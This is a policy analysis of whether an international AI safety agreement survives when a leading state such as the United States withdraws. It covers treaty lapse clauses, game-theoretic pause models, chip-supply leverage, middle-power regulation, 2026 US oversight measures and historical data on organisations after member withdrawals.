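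The model also treats defeat by a rival state as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie accept that most governments would prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI, and this makes defecting more attractive than the formula implies.

Each power stays in this agreement because it expects the other to leave too if it leaves. If one of them believed that the other would go on pausing alone, it would be much more tempted to leave.

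### Treaties that lapse when a key state leaves

Negotiators who expect one exit to lead to others can write that expectation into a treaty through a minimum-participation clause, which makes the obligations depend on how many states, or which ones, take part. Most such clauses only decide when a treaty comes into force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end just because its membership later falls below the number needed for it to come into force, unless it provides otherwise (United Nations, 1980). Under Article 70, a withdrawal normally ends obligations only between the state that leaves and each of the others (FCDO, 1980). The remaining members are still bound to one another, so negotiators who want an exit to end the treaty have to say so in it.

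Finke notes that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships, allowed any party to end the whole treaty after about 14 years, with two years' notice and without giving a reason. Japan eventually gave that notice.

A lapse clause, which ends a treaty if any member leaves, can greatly reduce the incentive to leave. In an example with ten identical states, each state that cooperates gives all ten a benefit of 1 but loses 3.5 itself. If all ten cooperate, each gets 6.5. A state that leaves while the other nine continue gets 9, so it is better off leaving. With a lapse clause, its exit would end all cooperation and leave it with 0, so it stays. The clause could therefore make cooperation among all ten stable, where self-interest would otherwise support only four members.

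States that could free-ride may still accept a minimum participation clause. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, modelled states setting the minimum themselves and found that a binding minimum can support a partial coalition. Experimental evidence is mixed. McEvoy and colleagues, in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, found that the mechanism worked very well when the best outcome needed every player. When it needed only some, players often deliberately blocked groups that would have been profitable, possibly because they thought it unfair that others could free-ride. A clause requiring both the United States and China would be closer to the first case if they were the treaty's only members, and closer to the second if other capable states stayed outside.

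The threat to let a treaty lapse also has to be believable. After one of ten states left, the other nine would get 5.5 each by continuing and nothing by stopping, so they would want to sign a replacement immediately. The clause would therefore do little to deter a state that foresaw this. In Barrett's 1998 theory, the states carrying out a punishment must have no collective reason to relent, which is why he finds that large agreements are hard to sustain even among patient governments.

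The other weakness is that a lapse clause only deters governments that weigh up the consequences. In the example with four small partners, the large state's exit removes 5 of the 9 units without a clause and all 9 with one, at least until the four agree a new treaty. The clause therefore lowers the expected loss only if it cuts the chance of exit by more than 44%, for example from 18% to below 10%. That is plausible if the large state is calculating its advantage, but much less so if a new president promised during the campaign to leave. With only three small partners, the clause does no extra harm, because they would stop anyway.

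Scher and colleagues also fear that one exit could lead to others, but their draft treaty places the burden of withdrawal on the state that leaves. That state must give 12 months' notice and let inspectors oversee the removal of its large chip clusters during that time. If it resumes dangerous AI work afterwards, the other members can act against it. In the notes, they suggest that nervous governments could go further and keep important AI infrastructure in third countries, where the hosts could seize or destroy it after a withdrawal. Under these terms, one state's exit does not release the others from the treaty. The terms would be very hard to enforce against the United States, which holds most of the hardware and might refuse to give it up.

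### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that states are identical, but Barrett says real ones are not. Carraro and Siniscalco report that simulations with unequal countries gave broadly similar results, but according to the FAO study, unequal countries can have more than one stable agreement. The same exit could then lead to different outcomes, depending partly on which states talked to each other first.

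Most of these models also allow only one agreement at a time. Carraro and Siniscalco describe later work in which states that reject one agreement can form another, and several agreements often coexist. If the United States left, some governments might stay in the original treaty with China while others joined a looser American arrangement. This would preserve more safety effort than a total collapse, although the two blocs could still race each other.

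The payoffs are less certain than they appear in the models. Nobody knows how much harm losing control of AI would do, and governments learn about it partly by watching one another. If the state with the best AI leaves, others may conclude that it has seen evidence of lower risk, or that it expects to win. Either conclusion could lead to further exits even if the danger hadn't changed. An alarming exit could instead persuade the remaining governments to take the problem more seriously. The record of withdrawals since 1909 and the simulations of the US exit from the Paris climate agreement, both discussed below, are better guides to the size of these reactions than the models.

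Domestic politics is almost entirely missing from this view. Carraro and Siniscalco list the role of voters and parliaments in ratification as a question for future work. Another country's exit can help opposition parties that also want to leave, or discredit them if the departing government is unpopular abroad. A government may also stay in an agreement that no longer benefits its country, only because withdrawal would need a vote it expects to lose.

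## The view that the remaining states can carry on

People who hold this view think the remaining governments can keep an agreement working after a leading AI state leaves. Some also expect those governments to influence the state that left, because its companies want customers and need suppliers in the remaining states. The case that cooperation can survive among the remaining members is fairly strong, but it is much harder to show that they could change what the leading state's developers do.

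### Cooperation without a dominant power

In the 1970s many scholars of international relations thought that open trade depended on a hegemon, a dominant state willing to bear most of the burden of keeping order. If they were right, cooperation would decay as American dominance did. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, accepted that American power had helped create the economic institutions of the time but denied that they needed it to survive. His central claim is that governments can maintain shared rules more easily than create them. Rules that no group of states could negotiate today may therefore last, provided the members still share important interests.

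Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, went further in 1985, using simple formal models to show that a dominant state's decline can leave states better off as a group, with a fairer division of the gains. As the dominant state shrinks, the others have more at stake, and a small group of them may gain enough from cooperation to sustain it on their own. In the example above, four small partners could do this after the large state left, but three could not. Gowa replied in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that critics of the older theory had overstated their case.

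Keohane was writing about a United States that had lost some of its dominance but still belonged to the main economic institutions. An exit is a harsher test of whether cooperation can continue. The closest he comes to discussing one is a point he repeated in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (2016), that American "egoism" would make the country less willing to invest in leadership.

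His argument also applies only to institutions that already exist. The Safety Report and the network of testing institutes do, and the report continued without American backing. But there is no cap on frontier training, so if the United States refused to join one, the other governments would have to create it, which is harder than maintaining an existing agreement. The survival record of international organisations since 1909, discussed below, is a more direct test of Keohane's claim.

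### When a reluctant member does more harm inside

The remaining states might even do better without a hostile member. Luke Kemp, a climate policy researcher, argued this about the Paris climate agreement in 2017, shortly before President Trump announced the first American withdrawal. In *Better out than in*, he asked which of the risks posed by a reluctant United States depended on its membership. He explained the argument to general readers in *The world will be better off if Trump withdraws*, published in The Conversation.

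| Risk | Would leaving make it worse? | Kemp's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The United States misses its emissions target | No | The agreement does not oblige members to meet their targets |
| It cuts climate finance | No | The agreement does not require the money, and the cuts were coming anyway |
| Other countries follow its example | Probably not | They respond more to what it does at home than to whether it is a member |
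| It obstructs negotiations | No, leaving would help | It has a veto only while it is a member |

The veto mattered because governments were still negotiating the agreement's detailed rules, which they planned to adopt in 2018. Kemp argued that others would not follow the US out, citing the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty. After President George W. Bush refused to ratify it in 2001, other governments agreed on the Marrakech Accords, which strengthened its rules. Kemp also hoped that an American exit would push the EU and China to form a climate bloc with a common carbon tariff, and noted that a later president could easily rejoin. He thought that leaving the underlying UN climate convention would be more likely to lead other countries to leave, but still better than staying.

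*Assessing the US Retreat from the Paris Agreement* (Climate Policy, 2018) reports that other commentators thought the US decision to withdraw was just as likely to undermine global cooperation as to stimulate action elsewhere. Kyoto is also only one precedent, and states can strengthen a treaty's rules without cutting emissions.

Kemp's reasoning fits most existing AI agreements quite well, because they too require very little of their members. American negotiators helped to weaken the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is a good example of the harm he had in mind.

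This reasoning fails for a binding cap on training. A cap would impose a duty that Paris never did, so leaving would free American developers from a real limit. A hostile United States could still do damage from inside, for example by using the veto it would have under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. But if inspectors were still enforcing the cap at American data centres, the other members would probably tolerate a lot of obstruction to keep that enforcement in place.

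### Conditions on market access

A government can require foreign developers to meet safety conditions before they sell in its market, and an American exit from an international agreement would not release American companies from those conditions. The EU has the strongest version of this power. Its AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, assess their risks and report serious incidents, with fines for those that do not comply.

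It is unclear how far these rules change models outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument by Christoph against the view above that the EU's code of practice has effects beyond Europe. When the EU passed its data protection law, companies rebuilt their systems for storing and handling data, so they had little reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere. With AI, by contrast, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk documentation. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where safety rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. That exception covers the models that matter most here, but the code binds only its signatories.

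Outside the EU, market conditions on developers barely exist. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty middle powers between 8 June and 30 July 2026, and outside experts checked the results. They recorded every provision on general-purpose AI in four areas:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them
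- prohibiting uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded that as a finding too.

Of the 382 provisions identified, only 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own in force, although EU law applies in two of them, France and Germany. Binding provisions also often do not cover the developer. The United Kingdom has twelve, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on a company that provides a general-purpose model.

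Only the EU and South Korea have binding duties on developers that apply across the whole economy. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about what the Korean law requires. They write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU makes developers evaluate their models, but in their detailed findings they count a Korean provision that does. The two laws also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, whereas Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model between the two thresholds would be subject to the stricter European duties but not the Korean ones, which makes it harder for the two governments to act together.

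Enforcement is weaker still. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

These counts come from legal texts, so they can understate a government's influence. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies read ministry guidance as an order, though Japan has no binding provisions. The study also leaves out defence and national security, and it takes some of its categories from EU law, which favours the EU in the comparison. Even so, the EU is the only one of the twenty that could put much legal pressure on an American developer soon after an exit. Applying that pressure would risk American retaliation and slower access to new models.

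### Chips and the machines that make them

Middle powers have a more direct hold on frontier development through the supply chain. TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in this chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each good that the main nuclear export control group covers has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

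Belfield proposes an agreement under which only countries with approved safety rules could import advanced chips. But his plan builds on American export controls, so it assumes that the United States takes part. If the United States left, the Netherlands and Taiwan would themselves have to put pressure on the home country of the chips' largest designers and buyers.

Withholding finished chips would work much faster than withholding chipmaking machines, because factories could keep using their existing machines. American data centres would keep the chips they already had, but at recent growth rates those chips would be a minority of the world's AI compute within a year or so.

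This would mainly hurt the suppliers. TSMC and ASML would lose some of their most valuable business, and Taiwan would confront the country it relies on for military support. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht agrees that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal". He thinks they might use it anyway if AI development left them badly enough off.

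Governments have used these controls against China. The Netherlands blocked sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China under American pressure, and Taiwan has considered tighter limits on chips. These cases involve suppliers cooperating with the United States, so they provide little evidence of how suppliers would act against it. No middle power has cut off American AI companies to win a safety concession.

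A threat might achieve something without a full embargo. The research organisation Forethought suggests that allies keep supplying chips in exchange for continued access to the United States' frontier AI. To stop the United States from abandoning the deal once it had superintelligence, allies could demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if it withdrew access. Forethought admits that its proposals are far from what governments would consider today. A United States that had just left a safety agreement would have little apparent reason to accept this deal.

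### A joint project

The remaining states could also pool money and researchers to build their own frontier models. Leicht estimates that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's introduction to an interview with him. Several rich countries could afford this together, but nobody has tried it on that scale.

The main obstacle might be access to chips rather than money. Belfield estimated in 2024 that, if developers keep scaling up as they have in the past, the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, more than the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. A joint project might need fewer, but most of its chips would probably still come from American companies, and the United States could block the sales. Belfield himself proposes an allied project led by the United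 States.

The members would also have to commit for years. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes binding, reciprocal procurement, in which governments promise to buy from one another's suppliers to give them dependable revenue. Each member could still commit fully to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs, an option Chatham House describes. The United States could offer members such deals one at a time until the project collapsed.

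A successful project would give the remaining states technical knowledge and somewhere to apply their own safety standards. It would also add a competitor in frontier AI development. If the states relaxed those standards to catch up, the project could increase the danger the original agreement was meant to reduce.

### Trade penalties

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to discourage free-riding on climate policy. Countries in a "climate club" would agree to a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. Staying out would then cost a country money, whatever it thought about the climate. No group of states has set up a club with such penalties.

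*The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump* (Sprinz, Sælen and colleagues, 2017) simulates clubs that use rewards, such as better access to members' markets. The model has 141 actors, counting the EU as one. Members must take emission-cutting measures worth at least 1% of their GDP. "Leaders" start a club, "followers" join if they at least break even, and "outsiders" never join.

In the clubs that relied on market access alone, changing the United States from a follower to an outsider lowered the covered share of world emissions by only 5 percentage points on average. That average includes cases where the United States would not have joined anyway. In many others, the club lost the United States' 14% of emissions but no other members. But coverage occasionally fell by as much as 60 points. Some clubs started by China, India, Brazil and South Africa grew to include the whole world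 when the United States was willing to follow, and attracted no new members when it was not. Losing the United States as a leader did more damage than losing it as a follower. Clubs without the United States could function, but they rarely covered more than half of world emissions.

Without the United States, a climate club could in principle still cover 86% of emissions, but an AI club of every other country, including China, would cover only 28% of the AI compute acquired since 2022. The simulation therefore supports the idea that other members would stay, but not that they could do without the United States.

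Penalties might bring the departing state back if it believed the threat. After the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, Christoph Böhringer and Thomas Rutherford modelled carbon tariffs against it and concluded that the threat was not credible. The United States could retaliate with tariffs on all goods. That might cost it more than complying with Paris, but China in particular would do better to accept the exit than to fight a trade war.

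Suppose, for illustration, that the leading state would lose 50 by returning to an agreement and 80 in a trade war, and that the remaining members would lose 60 in that war. The leading state would return if it were sure that they would fight. But if its return is worth only 40 to them, fighting would leave them worse off even if it brought the leading state back. A leading state that knows this can ignore their threat to fight.

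Some differences between AI and climate make a penalty for staying out less likely to work, and others make it more likely. A government that expects AI to bring military and economic dominance would accept a loss far greater than 50 to stay out, so the penalty would have to be larger. Taxing American AI services would also raise costs for the members' own businesses, which may have no good substitute. But an embargo on chips, unlike a general tariff, would directly hinder frontier development. And if the members believed that uncontrolled development could kill their own citizens, they might value the leading state's return at much more than 60. The threat would then be credible, though few governments have behaved as if they hold that belief.

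### Whether outside pressure backfires

Leicht thinks middle powers should largely stop trying to influence frontier development. He argues that the EU's rules hold only until they become a real burden, because an American developer can then enlist its own government against them. He also thinks the conditions that once helped such rules are gone. Europe's data protection law took hold when officials were settling technical matters with little political attention. The US government now watches closely for foreign rules on its technology companies, and European governments fear retaliation.

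He also expects the pressure to do harm. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety proposals as "European-style" regulation, and talking openly about constraining the country from abroad makes treaties harder to get. In middle powers, safety advocates lose influence when they ask governments to use scarce leverage on a global cause. If he is right, punishing the United States after an exit could make it less likely to return. He doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European rules on American AI companies. His evidence is mostly his reading of current politics, so the size of any backlash is a guess, but the administration's hostility to international AI rules gives his argument some support.

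Instead, he wants middle powers to prepare for AI that others build, by strengthening their defences against misuse and protecting their economies. Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Schwab and colleagues respond that middle powers have mostly made this change already. The great majority of these countries' provisions deal with how people use AI, for example in public services, banking and online platforms. Financial regulators can act especially quickly, because banks already answer to them. The focus on use weakens Leicht's complaint about misdirected effort, at least for legislation, but it supports his claim that these countries have little power over developers. He calls the safety chapter of the EU's code a very effective tool for putting the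 law into practice, but he doubts whether the EU would enforce it against serious opposition, which only a real dispute can settle.

Other replies focus more on supply chains than on regulation. In *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj argues that middle powers should pool their control over parts of the AI supply chain before they attempt anything as ambitious as Leicht's joint project. Like Forethought, guywj wants them to use this leverage to secure access to frontier AI. Access would protect their economies but would not by itself make the models safer. A government that promised to keep supplying chips in return for access could no longer threaten to withhold them over safety, unless the deal also included safety conditions.

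## The view that leaving an agreement costs little safety

The views above all assume that an agreement can make a leading AI state behave more safely than it otherwise would. The Trump administration and some researchers doubt this. The administration thinks global AI bodies add little safety and give rivals influence over the rules. The researchers think governments restrain a dangerous technology when it threatens their own interests, whether or not they have signed an agreement. If either group is right, a state could leave an agreement without much loss of safety.

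### The American government's case

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration supported cooperation among like-minded countries but objected that too many international efforts promote burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. It also objected that Chinese companies have influenced some of these efforts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to passages quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, described the White House as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though the administration had not decided how.

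Supporters of this view argue that a global body has to include China and Russia, which then get a say in rules for American companies. They think a few allies can agree more quickly on a specific harm and act on it. By this reasoning, the declarations that the United States has refused to sign since 2025 would have protected nobody.

The worry about rivals is reasonable for a body that sets binding limits. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, China could veto decisions about American training runs. The worry makes less sense for the Safety Report, which sets no rules. A state that leaves also gives up its own say while its rivals keep theirs, unless it leaves only to bargain for better terms. American negotiators were able to keep most private companies out of the Council of Europe treaty's default rules because the United States took part in the talks.

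The administration answers that the United States can shape global norms by staying ahead in the technology. That may well work for technical standards, since countries that buy American systems tend to adopt the standards that come with them. But other governments can't tell from a technological lead how carefully American developers will behave.

### When pausing serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues provide a theory for the second group, although they ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence is feasible and don't discuss exits. Critics of a moratorium say that each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the two-state model introduced earlier, that is true only under some conditions. Five quantities determine what each state gets:

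- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control of AI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.
- s is the level of safety, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

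The 0.85 reflects the 15% risk of catastrophe mentioned earlier. Let L be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much faster racing makes a state. If the rival pauses, a state does better by pausing when:

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

If the rival races, it does better by pausing when:

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

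For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If a government rates the harm from losing control above both thresholds or below both, an agreement doesn't change what it does, so an exit reduces safety little.

Between the thresholds, a government's choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will pause. The same formulas give the level of confidence it needs to pause too.

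| Cost of losing control (safe win = 1) | Confidence needed before pausing is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | Races even if certain that the rival will pause |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 8 | 3% |
| 10 | Pauses even if certain that the rival will race |

Suppose an American exit lowers China's confidence in an American pause from 60% to 30%. If China rates the harm of losing control of AI at 3, it switches from pausing to racing. If it rates the harm at 5, it keeps pausing, and at 2, it was already racing before the exit. An agreement matters most to governments that are moderately worried about losing control.

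Lowering W to 0.7 reduces the thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. Pausing also becomes easier when the technology is more uncertain, so raising σ to 0.2 reduces the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2. A modest lead can make a joint pause harder under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, although they describe near-parity as the position most likely to produce a race. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning, the follower will pause alongside it only once the cost reaches 2.8, compared with 1.6 for level states. With a much larger lead, the leader may pause alone while the follower races to catch up, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

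The exact numbers shouldn't be relied on much, because the model treats each state as a single decision-maker, leaves out elections and lets the states choose only once. In the model, a joint pause also ends with one state safely building superintelligence. An indefinite ban would rule that out, so a government that badly wants superintelligence might need to fear losing control more than these thresholds suggest before it would accept one.

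Roussel and colleagues cite polls to show that this fear is growing, including one in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. However, most of their evidence about governments is from 2023 and 2024, and includes the Biden executive order that President Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

### What the Paris precedent supports

Urpelainen and Van de Graaf (2017), in *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement*, made a similar argument about the first American withdrawal. They distinguished legal withdrawal from non-cooperation, by which they meant any failure to take part constructively. Like Kemp, they noted that the Trump administration could have dropped many federal climate policies while remaining a member.

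People who held this view of the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement expected American emissions to stay flat or fall anyway. Carbon emissions from the US energy sector fell 14% between 2007 and the end of 2016, partly because of the recession and partly because power companies were replacing coal with gas and wind. States such as California could also keep their own policies. The Obama administration's policies would not have met the American target for 2025, so the withdrawal put smaller emissions cuts at risk than meeting the target would have required.

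Urpelainen and Van de Graaf thought most other countries would also keep their pledges, which they had made for domestic reasons such as cleaner air and energy security. They were much more worried about climate finance, because the loss of American money could make poorer countries less willing to cooperate.

The argument holds where a country's own interests push it in the same direction as the agreement. Cheap gas helped lower American emissions, but commercial pressure in AI mostly pushes developers towards larger and faster training runs. A cap on training would therefore lose most of its effect on American companies after an exit, unless the US government was frightened enough to keep it. Testing models for hacking ability is closer to the emissions case, because the United States has its own networks to protect. Funding for a shared testing programme is more like climate finance, because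 much of the benefit goes to other countries.

### American oversight without a treaty

Events in 2026 offer a partial test of the national-interest argument. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking capabilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

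Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Access returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited for the administration's approval before launching the model more widely.

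According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, these steps together amount to licensing, because every developer has now seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government. The centre is a liberal think tank, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also described a "de facto licensing regime" to Semafor. The legal basis looks weak. According to Just Security, the June order could not lawfully have made approval compulsory without authority from Congress. The arrangement therefore depends largely on companies' fear of other measures, such as export controls, and a court or a future president could weaken it quickly.

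This is fairly good evidence that a government can act on AI risk without an international commitment. Four months after declining to back the Safety Report, the administration was influencing when the most capable American models reached the public. If the United States had left an agreement on testing models for cyber risks, it would probably have kept testing them. But the order does not limit how much compute a developer may use in training, so it is no substitute for a cap.

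### What national rules leave out

Domestic oversight misses some of the risk within the country. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, points out that the most capable models are often newly trained ones that companies have not disclosed. The June order allows developers to ask the government to assess a model still in development but doesn't require them to. A review tied to release could come too late if a company lost control of a model it was using only internally.

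American rules also have little influence on Chinese developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes a framework that relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which matters much less to Moonshot or Alibaba. The framework also explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. An agreement with China could at least commit Beijing to supervising those companies.

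The American measures also can't do much to reassure a rival. The administration has refused to publish the framework, so China cannot see which models it covers or what happens when one fails a test. In the moratorium model, American restraint that China can't observe does little to raise its confidence in a pause. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) shows how some Chinese scholars read American policy that June. Three days after the executive order, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The paper treats the two documents as parts of one national security policy and predicts that other countries will respond to faster military adoption by trying to catch up.

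Controls meant to protect one country can make its allies less willing to depend on it. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the June cutoff made other governments want their own AI more. Some 46 countries were already funding about 135 such projects in 2026, so the cutoff explains only part of that interest. If any of these projects reached the frontier, a future agreement would have another developer to include. Kerry recommends that the United States review leading models jointly with allied safety institutes. It isn't clear that the United States could do this. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, lists as unresolved whether the secret framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

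Incident reporting needs at least two governments, and the administration is pursuing it with China, its main rival. The two countries agreed at a summit in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that such talks help Washington understand China's progress and weaknesses. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Within a week the two governments had agreed to set up a channel, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

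The channel fits Helberg's preference for cooperation on particular harms without a global body, although China is hardly a like-minded partner. The channel also suggests that the administration considers domestic oversight insufficient. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings, but that would not oblige either side to send them. As of mid-November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A treaty could require reporting and define which incidents count, though a government might still hide an embarrassing one.

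### Researchers who kept meeting

Unofficial contacts between American and Chinese researchers continued while their governments were barely cooperating on AI. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a runner-up in an annual essay contest, argues that these contacts intensified. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks since 2019 and produced a shared glossary of AI terms, which they updated in January 2026. Leading scientists have met five times since 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on red lines for AI, including a rule against systems that copy themselves autonomously. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of priorities for safety research.

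The essay lists meetings and documents but does not measure how much research the two countries do together, so its claim that cooperation intensified is hard to check. Its explanation of why the contacts continued is more convincing. Private foundations pay for much of this work, and universities and independent groups can organise it without a diplomatic agreement. Climate cooperation between the two countries relied much more on presidents and their envoys, and it shrank when President Trump withdrew his support during his first term.

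That independence also limits what the researchers can achieve. The scientists in Beijing could agree that no AI system should copy itself, but they could not order a company to stop building such a system or inspect its data centre. China Focus finds no mechanism for bringing the shared glossary into American standards. Some of the Chinese institutions involved have direct government ties, which makes it harder for Western researchers to tell independent analysis from an official position.

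These contacts could replace some of the shared science that an exit would interrupt. They could also make a later treaty quicker to write, because the two sides would already have agreed on some of its terms. But they can't replace a government's promise to restrain its own developers, and the essay itself says that research cooperation is no substitute for coordination between governments.

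## Do organizations survive withdrawals? The record since 1909

The views described so far differ on what happens to an organisation after a member leaves. Many organisations should have collapsed after losing a member if one exit usually led to others, but most should have survived if Keohane was right about the staying power of existing institutions. States have been leaving international organisations since 1913, which gives us a century of cases to check, though none involves AI.

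*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) is the most thorough study of this question. It covers 532 organisations from 1909, the year the first one died, to 2014. To be included, an organisation needed at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and headquarters, and a full meeting of its members at least once every ten years. The paper counts an organisation as dead if its membership fell below three, it went ten years without a full meeting, or it dissolved its secretariat or headquarters. Organisations that merged with another or had a successor do not count as dead, so the world trade body GATT, which the WTO replaced in 1995, is not counted as a death. By these rules, 136 organisations died, about a quarter of the total.

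Only 7% of those deaths came after any member had withdrawn, so withdrawals can't explain most of them. About 13% of withdrawals were eventually followed by the organisation's death. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, points to other causes, mainly world wars and regional upheavals such as decolonisation, and more recently competition from newer organisations.

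### Founders and powerful members

To separate the effect of withdrawals from these other causes, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used survival models. The models compare each organisation that died with all the others that reached the same age, to test whether it was more likely to have just lost a member. They adjust for region, function, size, membership rules and the world wars. The researchers dated each withdrawal from the year the state announced it and looked for deaths in the following year.

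The result is a coefficient, which converts into a multiplier on the risk of death. A coefficient of 0 means no change, and 0.69 means the risk doubles. The ranges in the table follow from the study's standard errors.

| Type of withdrawal | Coefficient | Risk of death multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | 0.455 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Each additional member leaving | 0.264 | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
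| A founding member | 1.664 | 5.3 | 1.4 to 19.6 |
| An economically powerful member | −36.989 | almost 0 | not meaningful |

An average withdrawal has no statistically significant effect on an organisation's risk of dying, but the data don't rule out a large one. They are compatible with anything from less than half to six times the usual risk. The range is wide even with a century of records because only about 0.7% of organisations die each year.

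*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier draft by the same researchers, found that an organisation's risk of death roughly tripled when a third of its members left. The published version does not find this. One likely reason is that it excludes two small organisations whose membership fell below three, because withdrawal and death were then the same event. One of them, the Central Treaty Organization, was a Cold War alliance that lost Iran, Pakistan and Turkey in 1979, leaving only the United Kingdom. Excluding these cases makes sense statistically, but they are the closest match to an AI treaty between the United States and China alone, which would end if either left.

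Only a founder's exit clearly raises the risk that an organisation will end. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that an organisation loses leadership and legitimacy when a founder leaves, but they also describe cases in which the exit was a symptom of other problems. The Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization, a group of former French colonies, lost four founders between 1965 and 1974 and ended in 1985. Its members had been quarrelling over their ties to France and the group's purpose, which seems to explain both the exits and the organisation's end. The Warsaw Pact also lost founders before it ended, but the end of the Cold War caused both.

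The founder result also rests on very few deaths. At the usual death rate, the 74 withdrawals by founders would have been followed by about 0.5 deaths within a year, so five times that rate implies only two or three. The result is no longer statistically significant if the year is counted from when a withdrawal takes effect, usually a year or so after the announcement. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think organisations may have adapted to the loss by then.

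The estimated effect for powerful states is far larger, but it is much weaker evidence. A state counts as powerful if its GDP is in the top 20% of the organisation's members or among the top three. The coefficient is −37, which taken literally means that the departure of such a state cuts the organisation's risk of death by a factor of about 12 quadrillion. Models produce estimates like this when there are no deaths in the group being studied, because no finite reduction in risk fits zero deaths perfectly. The earlier draft, which covered dominant regional powers, had a similarly extreme result and reported that no organisation had died in the year such a power left.

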